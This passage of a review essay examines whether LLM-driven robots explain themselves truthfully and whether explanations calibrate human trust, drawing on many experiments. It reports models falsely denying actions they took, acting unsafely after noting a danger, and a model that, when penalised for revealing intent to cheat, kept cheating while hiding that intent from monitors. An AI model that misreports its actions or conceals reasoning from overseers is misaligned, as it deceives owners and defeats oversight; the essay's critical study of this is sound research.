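An evaluator with only the event log would treat the first three rows alike and see nothing wrong with the fourth. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the model had concluded, and the obvious place to look is its reasoning text. The 62 denials belong in the second and third rows. A better camera or map might correct the misperception in the first row, but it wouldn't make a model report what it already suspects. "I may have gone in" would have been an honest answer in every row except the first, where the model had no such doubt.

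Misreporting what the robot did is a more basic failure than naming the wrong cause. If an owner asks "Why did you go into my office?" and the robot falsely answers "I didn't", the owner is given no reason at all.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the experiments to expose failures and warn that the figures don't reflect real-world rates. With a hundred runs, the usual confidence interval for the rate in this scenario is 52% to 71%, but the runs don't show how often a robot in an actual building would end up in the wrong office and be asked about it. A rate this high in even one scenario still refutes the assumption that a model will report the information it has. A company that had tested the model's honesty only with written hypotheticals would have got a very reassuring result.

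### What models say they would do

Explanations also cover what a robot will do, and these can differ greatly from what it then does. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six vision-language models the same eleven tasks in six settings, ranging from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. Every instruction was harmless in itself, but something in the scene made it dangerous to carry out. In one task, a family member asked the robot to clear a knife off the chopping board when the only free space was a child's toy box. In every setting, the model had access to the information that revealed the danger.

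The share of episodes with an unsafe action rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. In the knife task, the models chose the toy box in 4 of 240 single answers, but when they issued commands one at a time, they put the knife there in 69 of 120 episodes. If a parent had asked beforehand whether they would ever put a knife in the toy box, the models would probably have firmly said no.

The models had usually noticed the danger. They flagged it before acting in 73% of all unsafe episodes, and in 55% of those in which they controlled the robot step by step. In another 32% of the step-by-step episodes they didn't mention it, but they may have either missed it or left it out. Because the models often flag danger before acting, there is good reason to keep their reasoning text. If a robot later claims it didn't realise the box was for toys, but it mentioned the toys in its reasoning text ten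 seconds earlier, its owner can show that the claim is false.

Alt found the increase only in the three open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, while the three closed models showed no measurable change as a group and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%. This is hard to reconcile with the large drop that Bhamidipaty and colleagues report for Claude models. The difference may be partly because Claude's failures in their simulator came largely from misreading the surroundings, whereas SayDo's prompts and images always contained the clue. The versions and scenarios also differed, and one team had picked its scenarios to make models fail. These results therefore don't show that every LLM becomes less truthful when given a robot arm, or that closed models are unaffected.

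A robot may also get its own past wrong simply because the model no longer has access to it. In SayDo's step-by-step settings, the model received camera frames from only its last three turns and none of its earlier reasoning. If someone asked such a model on turn 20 why it had moved a beaker on turn 5, it would have neither the picture nor the reasoning from that turn and could only reconstruct a likely motive. Engineers can fix this easily by storing both and supplying them with the question.

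### Reasoning text as an explanation

Reasoning text has two advantages over an answer to "why?" given afterwards. The model writes it before the action, so it can't tailor the text to a later complaint. In many systems the text also goes back into the model as input for the next step, so it may help cause the action. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) discusses a stronger argument by Emmons and colleagues: if a model can't solve a task without writing out intermediate steps, the computation has to show up in what it writes. When Emmons and colleagues forced a wrong intermediate step into the text, the final answer changed with it.

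This argument is strongest for long problems, such as planning an afternoon's cleaning around three people's timetables, and much weaker for quick judgements. A model can score vacuuming from 1 to 5 with a single token and no reasoning text, so if it does write some text first, the text need not include whatever determined the score.

The reasoning that language models write out is incomplete often enough to matter. Foutter and colleagues cite early experiments in which researchers altered this text or made models answer early, and found that a plausible rationale may not reflect the model's computation. They also cite a 2025 paper by Arcuschin and colleagues, which found unfaithful reasoning in naturalistic settings rather than artificial tests.

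Training can make the omissions worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning showed it meant to cheat on a task. The model kept cheating but hid its intent. They advise against putting strong training pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

A robot maker would face the same temptation, because customers won't like reading "There are people in the way, but the owner insisted, so I'll start." If the maker trains the model not to write such sentences, the robot may still start with people in the way but no longer write that it is doing so, and the guest with the broken wrist loses the best evidence there was.

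### Whether robots act on their reasoning text

Some vision-language-action models write a short text before the robot moves. Their designers often present this text as a way for people to read the robot's plan and correct it. Whether that works depends on how much the text controls the movement, which several teams have measured.

Trinh and colleagues studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a new text before every ten movement steps. In ten simulated tabletop tasks, they renamed the objects in the instruction, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". The model nearly always failed when it reasoned from the wrong instruction. They then kept the wrong instruction but inserted the text that the model would have written with the right one. Success rose by 47.8 percentage points, with increases in all ten tasks, which shows that the text influenced the model's movements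 and was not just commentary.

Success still fell 38.0 points short of the runs with a correct instruction, although the researchers had predicted a gap of 5 to 15. The wrong instruction had therefore cost 47.8 + 38.0 = 85.8 points, and the right text won back a little over half. The likeliest explanation for the rest is that the instruction also reaches the movements directly, by just the sort of side route that the strict definition of faithfulness rules out. (The way the researchers inserted the text differs slightly from how the model normally produces it, and they didn't measure what that does to success.)

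In the reverse test, the researchers left the instruction intact and renamed the objects in the reasoning text. Success fell by only 20.8 points, so the robot often did the task correctly even when its text named the wrong objects. Someone reading that text would have expected the robot to handle the cream cheese, for example, when it was actually turning on the stove.

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), the model's written reasoning influences its decisions more strongly. The researchers kept each piece of reasoning plausible and reversed only the direction it concluded with, for example changing right to left. The accuracy of the model's navigation decisions collapsed, as expected if the model was following the conclusion of its written reasoning.

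A Stanford result at first seems to contradict Trinh's. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to predict mistakes in reasoning text and steer the text towards correct statements. They tried this on DeepThinkVLA too. The accuracy of its claims about whether the robot was holding an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its success rate over 1,509 simulated episodes hardly changed. In one example, the model wrote that it was grasping the cream cheese while the robot was still approaching it. Correcting the sentence made little difference to the movement.

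I think these two results fit together once we look at which information each team changed.

In Trinh's tasks, all ten goals are possible in the same scene, so the robot can only learn which one to pursue from words. The wrist camera, however, shows whether the gripper is holding something, and the model can act on the image regardless of what it has written. Its text therefore indicates fairly well which object it is after, but poorly how it judges its grip. Karnik and colleagues add that, in Trinh's experiments, the movements depended on the objects named in the text but hardly on the order of the steps, the spatial terms or whether the text was coherent. This makes the text less useful as an explanation, because an explanation depends mostly on how its parts connect.

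The driving model that Karnik and colleagues tested, Alpamayo 1.5, responded much better. In one scene it wrote that it would accelerate because the light for going straight was green, although it was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers replaced this with text about the arrow, the car slowed towards a stop. Steering the text raised its correctness from 75.9% to 90.0%, and the collision rate on 300 difficult clips fell by 30.4%.

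Yet text that can influence a car doesn't always describe what the car is doing. Foutter and colleagues took 66 driving scenes and used an image generator to add a hazard to each, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist. They then checked whether the text and the path both responded to the hazard, and whether the text gave it as the reason. Four models, including Alpamayo 1.5, met all three conditions in only 4.5% to 7.6% of scenes, or three to five of the 66. These percentages are rough, because the generated images were unlike anything in the models' training and another AI model did the judging. Still, in at least two cases the text would have misled a reader about what the car would do. With the cyclist, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield and then steered without slowing down. Another model wrote that it should slow down and sped up.

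Other driving models seem to base their plans on something other than their stated reasoning. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that planning got drastically worse when researchers removed background information that the models received as text. This happened even when they trained a model to reason first and then trained a planner on the model's own reasoning. A passenger who read that reasoning would have learned little about what the plan relied on.

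*Fast ECoT* (2025) measures the dependence step by step. The researchers interrupt the model after *i* steps of reasoning, force it to act, and compute

AF*ᵢ* = |*Aᵢ* − *A*|,

the distance between this early action and the action *A* that it chooses after all the steps. A large distance means that the later steps mattered. The distance was notably small when the model had to act before writing anything, so it would have done much the same without reasoning. The researchers suspect that this is because they built it from a model that had never needed reasoning text. They also tried letting the robot act while the text was still being updated. That version was generally less faithful, probably because the text lagged behind the movements.

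A robot can also describe a plan correctly and then fail to carry it out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, found that their model's written plans were 100% accurate on familiar tasks, and that most failures came from the movements. In one example the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm took the cream cheese. They had the model propose several sequences of movements, simulated each one, and ran only the one whose outcome matched the plan. This method raised success by 8% on familiar tasks. It also makes the text a better description of what the robot will do, though it doesn't show that the plan contains the model's real reasons.

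Training can also make a model's text more consistent with the scene and the path, and Foutter and colleagues rewarded their driving model for this consistency. On about 20,000 held-out scenes from Germany, scene, text and path were all consistent in 61.4% of its outputs, compared with 43.4% for a model that they had rewarded only for accurate driving. The path became slightly less accurate. The gain in consistency is large, but a model rewarded for its text may learn to write whatever the judge accepts, a risk related to the one that Baker and colleagues found. The hazard scenes were meant to check whether the improvement went beyond satisfying the judge, and there the new model beat its rivals by about two scenes out of 66.

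### Sorting explanations by theme

Researchers can learn something from an LLM's explanations without testing them, but they cannot learn whether the explanations are true. In a June 2026 study, for example, 66 university students held conversations in 24 groups, each with two robots. At every turn, an LLM decided whether a robot should join in and explained the decision. The researchers collected 610 of these explanations and sorted them into five recurring themes. Most were about helping the conversation along by encouraging agreement, participation or a smooth flow. In some groups, both robots had the role of moving the discussion forward, while in others one robot had to oppose. The explanations for the opposing robot focused more on the group's goal.

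A designer can use the themes found in the explanations to check that the explanations suit the robot's role, or to spot a subject that never comes up. But the themes don't show whether the explanations are true. The researchers could have found the same themes if the LLM had made a robot speak every fourth turn regardless of the conversation, and had then written something about participation. The difference between the roles doesn't show it either, because a model instructed to oppose will probably write like an opponent whatever prompted it to step in. To test whether the explanations are true, somebody would have to replay the conversations with a quiet student made talkative, and see whether the decision and the explanation changed together.

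### A result that would settle the question

A convincing test would compare a model's explanations of its own decisions with an outsider's guesses. Researchers could stage a few hundred scenes for a household robot whose decisions are made by an LLM, choosing scenes in which the obvious cause of a decision differs from the real one, such as music playing in an empty room. The robot's model would generate an explanation for each decision, and so would a different model given only the scene and the action. People would then read one of the two explanations and predict what the robot would do after a single change, such as turning off the music.

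If the robot's own explanations led to clearly better predictions, especially when the real cause was unexpected, they would contain information about the model that an outsider can't see. If they did no better, the doubters would be right, and the robot's explanations would be no more useful to its owner than those of any other chatbot. The test would need several models and at least one physical robot, given how much the results differ between DeepThinkVLA and Alpamayo.

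False reports like the one about the office need to be counted separately. This would require comparing what the robots told people with their event logs on a random sample of ordinary working days, and recording how often the model had the right information when it gave a wrong answer.

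## Whether explanations make trust fit the robot's reliability

In an invented example, a household robot makes 100 suggestions to its owner, such as throwing out a carton of milk or putting off the vacuuming, and 70 of them are right. Without explanations, the owner accepts 60% of the suggestions, right and wrong alike, including 18 of the 30 wrong ones. If the robot then adds explanations that are merely persuasive, the owner might accept 80% of all suggestions, including 24 wrong ones. If the explanations are informative, the owner might accept 90% of the right suggestions and only 30% of the wrong ones, which reduces the number of wrong suggestions accepted to 9.

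| | No explanation | Persuasive | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted (of 70) | 42 | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 30) | 18 | 24 | 9 |
| All suggestions accepted | 60 | 80 | 72 |
| Share of accepted suggestions that are wrong | 30% | 30% | 12.5% |

With persuasive explanations, the owner accepts 14 more right suggestions and 6 more wrong ones. A researcher who counted only accepted suggestions would conclude that these explanations worked best. But the extra suggestions do more harm than good overall if a wrong one does more than about 2.3 times (14/6) as much harm as a right one does good. That is likely if the robot gives advice about medicines and unlikely if it chooses music.

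An informative explanation has to differ between right and wrong suggestions. Suppose the robot adds "but I'm not sure" to 10% of its right suggestions and 60% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a suggestion with this warning is right is

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28,

and the same calculation gives 0.84 for a suggestion without it. If the robot gave the warning equally often in both cases, both figures would be 0.70 and the owner would learn nothing from it.

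Researchers can measure stated trust by asking people how much they trust a robot, or measure reliance by watching whether people follow its advice, bet on it or stop checking it. To measure calibrated trust, they need to use a robot that is sometimes wrong and count reliance on its right and wrong decisions separately. Most of the experiments on robots' explanations don't do this.

### Trust in a robot that works

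Doğan and colleagues cite one experiment to support their claim about trust, from *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019). The experimenters taught a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps, using recordings from a sensor glove worn by people who opened them. The robot learned the sequence of steps, such as grasping, pushing and twisting, and what its gripper should sense at each point.

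The researchers then showed videos of the robot to 150 people. One group saw only the video. The other four groups each also saw a live display of the steps, a live display of the forces on the gripper, both, or a written summary afterwards. Everyone rated their trust after two demonstrations. They then watched new videos without explanations and chose the robot's actions from a list of eight.

| What people saw | Average trust | Correct predictions |
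|---|---|---|
| Video only | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Video and written summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Video and live forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Video and live steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Video, live steps and live forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |

The live display of steps raised trust by about ten points, and the written summary didn't raise it. Yet people who had read the summary predicted the robot's actions better than people who had only watched, so they seem to have learned something about the robot without trusting it more. With about 30 people per group, that difference is only a little over twice its standard error. Smithsonian magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves*, an article by two of the researchers, concludes that people prefer step-by-step explanations. But the summary came after the robot had finished, so its timing may have mattered as much as its form. Either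 way, the result is awkward for robots that use an LLM to explain themselves, because an LLM can most easily provide a few sentences after the event.

Showing people the forces did little to increase their trust, although the robot worked best when it used both the steps and the forces. People can therefore trust an explanation that leaves out the forces, even though they help the robot succeed. But Edmonds and colleagues didn't vary the robot's reliability, so they couldn't test whether the trust was deserved.

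Explanations don't always raise trust, even briefly. Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022), in *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, had 92 people watch videos of two simulated humanoid robots playing a complicated version of tic-tac-toe. In two of the three groups, one robot gave reasons for its moves, such as blocking its opponent, while the other only announced its moves. After each of three clips, people bet on the winner. The robot that gave reasons received 90 of the 183 bets (49%). People rated it as more human-like, but not as significantly more intelligent or competent.

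These people were right not to favour the explaining robot, because both robots used the same trained neural network and were equally good players. Its reasons came from 12 hand-written rules that found a justification for each move after the network had chosen it, and they gave no information about the network's skill. The control group, in which neither robot explained anything, placed 57 of its 93 bets on the red robot. Ambsdorf and colleagues suspect that its colour or slightly higher voice, among other things, led people to prefer it.

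### A scout with a faulty camera

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, came much closer to measuring calibrated trust, because they varied both the robot's ability and its explanations. They analysed data from 140 people who played three missions of an online game. In each mission, a robot scouted eight buildings and reported whether each was safe, and the player decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. Putting on the gear took time, but a player who entered a dangerous building without it died in the game and had to restart the mission. Some players had a robot that was always right, while others had one whose faulty camera sometimes missed gunmen.

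Some of the robots gave only a verdict. Others added a confidence figure, such as 78%, or listed what the camera, microphone and chemical sensor had picked up. The explanations made a large difference with the faulty robot.

| Players with the faulty robot | Verdict only | With confidence | With sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Advice followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
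| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

The increase in advice followed was not statistically significant, but correct decisions rose sharply, which suggests that players became more selective. We can estimate by how much. Let *r* be the share of the robot's verdicts that were right, *a* the share of right verdicts that players followed, and *b* the share of wrong verdicts that they followed. Then

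advice followed = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*,

correct decisions = *ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*),

and subtracting the second from the first leaves (1 − *r*)(2*b* − 1). The researchers put the robot's errors at 16.7%. For players who heard only the verdict, the difference is 74.2 − 71.9 = 2.3 percentage points, so 2*b* − 1 = 2.3/16.7 and *b* is about 0.57. They followed roughly 57% of the wrong verdicts and 78% of the right ones. Players who also heard a confidence figure followed about 28% and 96%, and those who heard the sensor readings about 34% and 91%. These estimates come from group averages and assume that every group met the same share of errors, but the pattern is that of the informative explanations in the invented example.

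The trust ratings are less reassuring. A faulty robot that explained itself scored about 6.1, and the perfect robot scored between 6.2 and 6.6 depending on its explanations. People therefore trusted a robot that was wrong one time in six almost as much as one that was never wrong. Wang, Pynadath and Hill accept that this may look like a problem, and suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. That seems reasonable, since people can use the robot's confidence figures to judge when to follow it. But a player who trusted the robot enough to ignore those figures would go back to following many of its errors.

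Confidence figures may also make people less likely to follow a reliable robot. Players followed 93.4% of the perfect robot's verdicts when it gave no explanation and 87.8% when it gave a confidence figure. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is what we would expect if some players took a confidence of 78% as a reason to ignore good advice.

These explanations worked because the software filled in ready-made sentences with the robot's own probabilities and sensor readings. When the camera missed a gunman, another sensor might still pick up signs of danger, and the conflict lowered the robot's confidence. The explanation therefore changed when the robot was more likely to be wrong. If an LLM stated every verdict with equal confidence, the explanations would no longer show this difference.

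Players who heard a confidence figure also felt that they understood how the robot made decisions, though the figure did not explain this. A robot's success can create the same feeling. Among players whose robot gave no explanations, those with a perfect robot rated their understanding of its decisions at 5.82 out of 7, while those with a faulty one rated theirs at 3.66. This makes studies that correlate explainability with trust harder to interpret, since people may find a system both clear and trustworthy simply because it works.

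Correlations between explainability and trust are common but weak. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, mainly of AI other than generative models, and found an average correlation of 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196 squared). The results also varied between studies much more than chance would produce. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys, and the rest used interviews and observation. Even a much stronger correlation would not show that trust matches a system's reliability, because persuasive explanations that raised trust in a bad system would strengthen the correlation too.

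*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has better evidence of a practical benefit. Participants answered questions with help from a virtual agent that explained its answers, and explainability correlated with both their performance and their trust. They saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn when the agent was wrong. Owners of household robots often don't get this feedback. For example, an owner who throws milk away doesn't find out whether it was still good.

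### When surveys miss a change in behaviour

People can change how they behave towards a robot without changing how much they say they trust it. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, had 60 people play the video game Snake while a small robot crossed a map beside them. The players had to press a button whenever the robot entered certain squares. The experimenter told all of them which squares to report, and told half of them that the robot was "programmed to avoid" those squares.

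A player who trusts the robot can spend more time looking at the game, so the researchers treated good play as a sign of reliance. On the first two maps, players who had heard the explanation pressed more keys and lost fewer games. By the third map, both groups played about equally well. The effect of the explanation differed significantly between maps for both measures (p = 0.045 for key presses and 0.014 for lost games), but the differences between the groups were not significant on any single map.

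In the questionnaires, however, the explanation had no overall effect on trust ratings. The ratings did drop clearly when the robot made an error, so people were paying attention to it. If the researchers had relied on questionnaires alone, they would have concluded that the explanation did nothing.

The advantage was brief, since each run took about a minute and the players without an explanation had caught up by the third. This supports the doubters' point that a track record can largely replace an explanation, at least when the task is simple and people can watch the robot.

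The robot may not have deserved the extra reliance. It entered a forbidden square in two of each player's three runs, so the experimenter's explanation of its programming was a poor guide to its behaviour. This did no harm, because players in both groups reported errors quickly and accurately. The explanation also gave people a standard to judge the robot by, and those who had heard it and then saw an error rated the robot's malfunction as most severe.

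*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) also measured reliance directly, though with an AI system without a robot body. It compared two kinds of counterfactual explanation, which describe what would have changed a decision. The vacuuming robot could give a single value, such as "I would have started if one person had been here", or an interval, such as "I would have started with anywhere from zero to two people here". Only intervals significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, and only when participants could see all the information the AI had used. When the researchers hid key information, every group relied on the AI in most scenarios, at similar rates. This is a concern for household robots, because their owners rarely know all the information that the camera and the language model have used.

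### Reasons that people can't check

An explanation may change people's behaviour through its content or merely by sounding like a reason. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these effects in a simulated office. A robot first led each participant to a meeting room by a roundabout route that included a figure of eight around some cubicles. When an emergency began, a crowd ran to the left, while the robot pointed to an exit on the right and asked the participant to follow.

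| The robot's message | Participants who followed it |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| A request to follow | 22% |
| The request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

"Because I am a robot" is an empty explanation, since participants could see that already. It did hardly any better than the plain request. With about 60 people in each group, 15 followed the robot instead of 13, and the difference was not significant. If the true effect is only three percentage points, researchers would need roughly 3,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm that empty reasons persuade people, as the older psychological research on placebic explanations suggests. It doesn't rule it out either. (The group that received no message took part in an earlier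 experiment, so comparisons with it are less secure.)

The reason about the closest exit had a much larger effect, which I find more worrying. Both exits were equally far away, so the robot's route was no shorter than the crowd's. The participants couldn't check this, and they had just watched the same robot take a ridiculous route to a meeting room. Even so, 26 people followed it, twice as many as after the plain request. The explanation was relevant, specific and easy to understand, as designers want explanations to be, and it made people rely more on a robot that had given them no grounds to.

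A longer explanation, which described the robot's training and how its camera helped it find the exit, persuaded no more people than the short one. Nayyar and colleagues warn that explanations can cause overtrust regardless of their content. They had planned to repeat the experiment with physical robots, but the pandemic postponed this. People may behave differently in a real building.

Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, studied explanations that people can reject as implausible. They showed 292 Americans a picture of a person or a small humanoid robot offering a cookie, sometimes with two dollars for eating it. The person or robot explained that the cookies were left over from a meal with friends. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the plausibility of this explanation at 5.45 when it came from the person and 2.75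 when it came from the robot.

People who found the explanation more plausible trusted whoever gave it more, suspected fewer bad intentions and were more willing to eat the cookie. Robots don't eat cookies, so anyone who trusted the robot because they believed its explanation was relying on a falsehood. But Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility without varying it, so people who already trusted robots may have been more willing to believe this one.

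The robot's story was at least easy to doubt. If it had said that a nearby bakery was giving away samples, most people would probably have believed it, true or not. LLMs are very good at producing plausible explanations like this, so as robots' explanations improve, people will be less able to recognize false ones by how implausible they sound.

### Winning trust back after a failure

Many designers want explanations mainly for after a robot has failed. Esterwood and Robert combined 22 experiments with 3,763 participants that compared trying to repair trust with not trying. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood calls the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

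A robot can also regain trust by succeeding. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered online experiment in which people watched videos of a robot picking up an object and putting it down. Most of the first videos contained one of five kinds of failure, and two successes followed. After each video, participants bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. This is a good measure because betting on the robot only makes sense if you think it will succeed more than half the time. Successes restored people's belief in the robot without any apology or explanation, and a success right after a failure helped as much as one with no failure before it.

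In the construction-style tasks studied in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust also depended more on the robot's performance than on its expressions. Average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a successful delivery and fell to 57.0 after a failure. The robot's facial and spoken expressions restored some of the lost trust, but they improved ratings of its communication more than ratings of its competence. The researchers conclude that an apology is not enough where credibility depends on the work itself. They also suggest that older workers respond better to explanations and evidence of the robot's work, and younger workers to brief expressive signals.

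Expressive behaviour didn't stop a robot's mistakes from reducing trust either. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) had 50 people talk and make decisions with Pepper, which sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted them or pushed illogical suggestions. For some participants it gestured, nodded and made eye contact, and for others it kept still. Its errors reduced both trust and its influence on decisions in either case. With the expressive robot, people whose oxytocin levels were higher during its errors trusted it less and took its advice less often, although oxytocin is popularly known as the love hormone. The experiment didn't test explanations, but it shows that people can become suspicious of a friendly robot when they can see its mistakes. People in the evacuation couldn't see whether the robot's claim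 about the exit was wrong.

The cause a robot gives for its failure also affects how far trust recovers. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), explaining the failure as an error repaired people's belief in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining it as a deliberate choice repaired only their belief in its ability. The results were the same for human and robotic partners.

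This matters for social robots because they often have to explain choices rather than errors. A robot that ignores its owner's instruction to vacuum because guests are present has made a choice, and Webb, Huang and colleagues point out in *When Robots Say No* that people may doubt a robot's integrity when it declines a request. The robot would probably win back more trust by falsely blaming a sensor than by admitting the choice. Training an LLM to produce the explanations that best restore trust could therefore teach it to describe choices as errors.

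A robot can also repair trust in ways other than explaining itself. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) reports that compensation was the most effective repair strategy in an online experiment where a robot repeatedly let its partner down. It raised trust and willingness to work with the robot again, and reduced discomfort. An owner whose robot has knocked over a plant may well prefer that the robot clean up the soil rather than explain its route.

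The benefit of an explanation may also depend on what people expected of the robot. Yadollahi and colleagues conclude from their museum videos that a good explanation can make a real difference when expectations are low. But neither robot in the videos had to show that it would do better next time.

That omission matters because trust should recover only if the robot has become reliable again, or if the failure was a fluke. Suppose the robot fails to mop up a spill because someone has left a sock over its camera. Once the owner removes the sock, trust should return fully. If the robot missed the spill because it can't see clear liquids, the owner should keep trusting it with soup but not with water. A good explanation would lead the owner to the right level of trust in each case. Yet an experimenter who measured only how far trust recovered would count the second explanation as a failure.

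### Explanations written by language models

The most informative of these experiments didn't use LLM-written explanations. Edmonds and colleagues displayed the robot's steps and forces; Wang, Pynadath and Hill used templates; and Ambsdorf and colleagues used hand-written rules. In the Snake, evacuation and cookie experiments, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves.

Sotomi, Kodi and Arab tested LLM-written explanations, as did Zhang, Guo and colleagues and the designers of the retirement-home robot. In all three studies, people approved of some explanations that were baseless or misleading, but nobody had to decide whether to follow a robot that might be wrong.

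Research on written AI advice gives some idea of how explanations might affect trust in robots. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people rely too much on an AI's answer when an explanation in ordinary language supports it. People tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. The paper proposes giving a supporting explanation only when the user's trust is low, in the hope that people will accept more of the AI's right answers without accepting as many more of its wrong ones.

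A robot that did this would need a good estimate of its owner's trust. It would also need to determine whether the owner's doubts were justified, because a doubtful owner may have noticed that the milk smells fine. If the robot then argues persuasively for throwing the milk out, it talks the owner out of a correct judgement.

In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) aim for "justified trust". This requires a robot's abilities to meet people's expectations and its communication to make its behaviour understandable. They think LLMs are promising for explaining a robot's behaviour as it happens, but warn that the explanations can be both convincing and misleading. They recommend combining words with movement and graphics, and adjusting the level of detail to the listener. These measures don't make an explanation informative if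 it is worded just as confidently when the robot is wrong as when it is right.

Researchers could test whether explanations make trust fit a robot's reliability by giving people one of two robots run by LLMs, one right about 90% of the time and the other about 60%. Each person would get either no explanations, the model's own explanations, sentences built from the robot's log and confidence figures, or sentences from a second LLM given only the robot's suggestions. Over several weeks, the researchers would record what share of the right suggestions people followed (*a*) and what share of the wrong ones (*b*). If the model's own explanations widened the gap *a* − *b* more than the second LLM's did, they would be helping people tell good suggestions from bad. If both kinds raised *a* and *b* together, then even if people liked them, they would be causing overtrust.

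The robots' errors would have to arise naturally. In the scouting game, the researchers gave the robot a faulty camera but left its other sensors intact, so it had some evidence of danger when it missed a gunman. A model that mistakes a pile of coats for guests may have no such evidence, so its explanations could sound as confident when its suggestions are wrong as when they are right.

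## Whether explanations save time in joint work

Doğan and colleagues cite one experiment as evidence that explanations make interaction more efficient. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested whether explanations help people with no robotics training work out what has gone wrong with a robot and how to fix it.

### Finding the fault and the remedy

Their robot was a simulated Fetch, a wheeled base with one arm, that had to carry an object such as a milk carton from the dining table to the kitchen counter. It could fail because the object was missing, hidden, too far away or too close to other things, or because the robot was lost or had a faulty motor controller.

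Seventy online participants first watched the robot succeed three times. They then saw six failures without any explanation, and named the cause of each and a remedy for it. After that they did the same for twelve more failures. One group still got no explanation, and each of the other four groups got one of the kinds below. (The examples, slightly shortened, are for a hidden object.)

| What the explanation contained | Example |
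|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Failed action and cause | The robot could not find the object because it is hidden from view. |
| Previous action and failed action | The robot finished scanning where it was but could not find the object. |
| Previous action, failed action and cause | The robot finished scanning where it was but could not find the object because it is hidden from view. |

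Someone who always blames a hidden object will be right about every hidden object and wrong about everything else. To avoid rewarding this, Das and colleagues used the F1 score,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where, for a given cause, *R* is the share of its failures that the person recognised, and *P* is the share of the person's answers naming that cause that were right. With six equally common causes, someone who always blames a hidden object has *R* = 1 and *P* = 1/6 for hidden objects, which gives an F1 of only 0.29. The researchers compared how much people's scores rose between the first six failures and the last twelve.

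People who got the cause improved the most. Compared with those who got no explanation, they gained roughly 1.2 standard deviations more at identifying the fault (p = 0.001) and 1.0 more at choosing the remedy (p = 0.007). They also gained about 0.8 more at identifying the fault than people whose explanations left out the cause (p = 0.014). (The sizes are estimates from the published test statistics, assuming 14 people in each group.)

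Das and colleagues conclude that the best explanation combines the cause with the previous action. This combination was especially useful for faults that people couldn't see in the pictures, such as a robot that had lost track of its position. The evidence is weaker for including the previous action than for including the cause. People who got the combined explanation differed significantly from people who got no explanation, but the researchers report no significant difference from people whose explanation left out only the previous action.

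Later work suggests that recounting a robot's history can even mislead people. Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, adapted the experiment to a simulated inspection robot at a petrol station and analysed 238 sets of responses. Explanations that gave a cause again helped people identify the fault. Explanations that recounted the robot's previous actions without giving a cause didn't help, but made people more confident in their answers. People who are confident in a wrong answer will probably spend longer on the wrong repair.

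In a second experiment, with 41 people, Das and colleagues had a small neural network write the explanations. The network had learned from failures in the kitchen, and people now saw the robot fail in an office. The generated explanations did about as well as the hand-written ones, but with 12 to 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Compared with no explanation, the generated ones clearly helped people identify the fault (p = 0.0005), but their advantage for choosing the remedy just missed significance (p = 0.06). The researchers had picked the best of ten trained networks by its accuracy on the same office failures that people then saw, which probably inflated its results.

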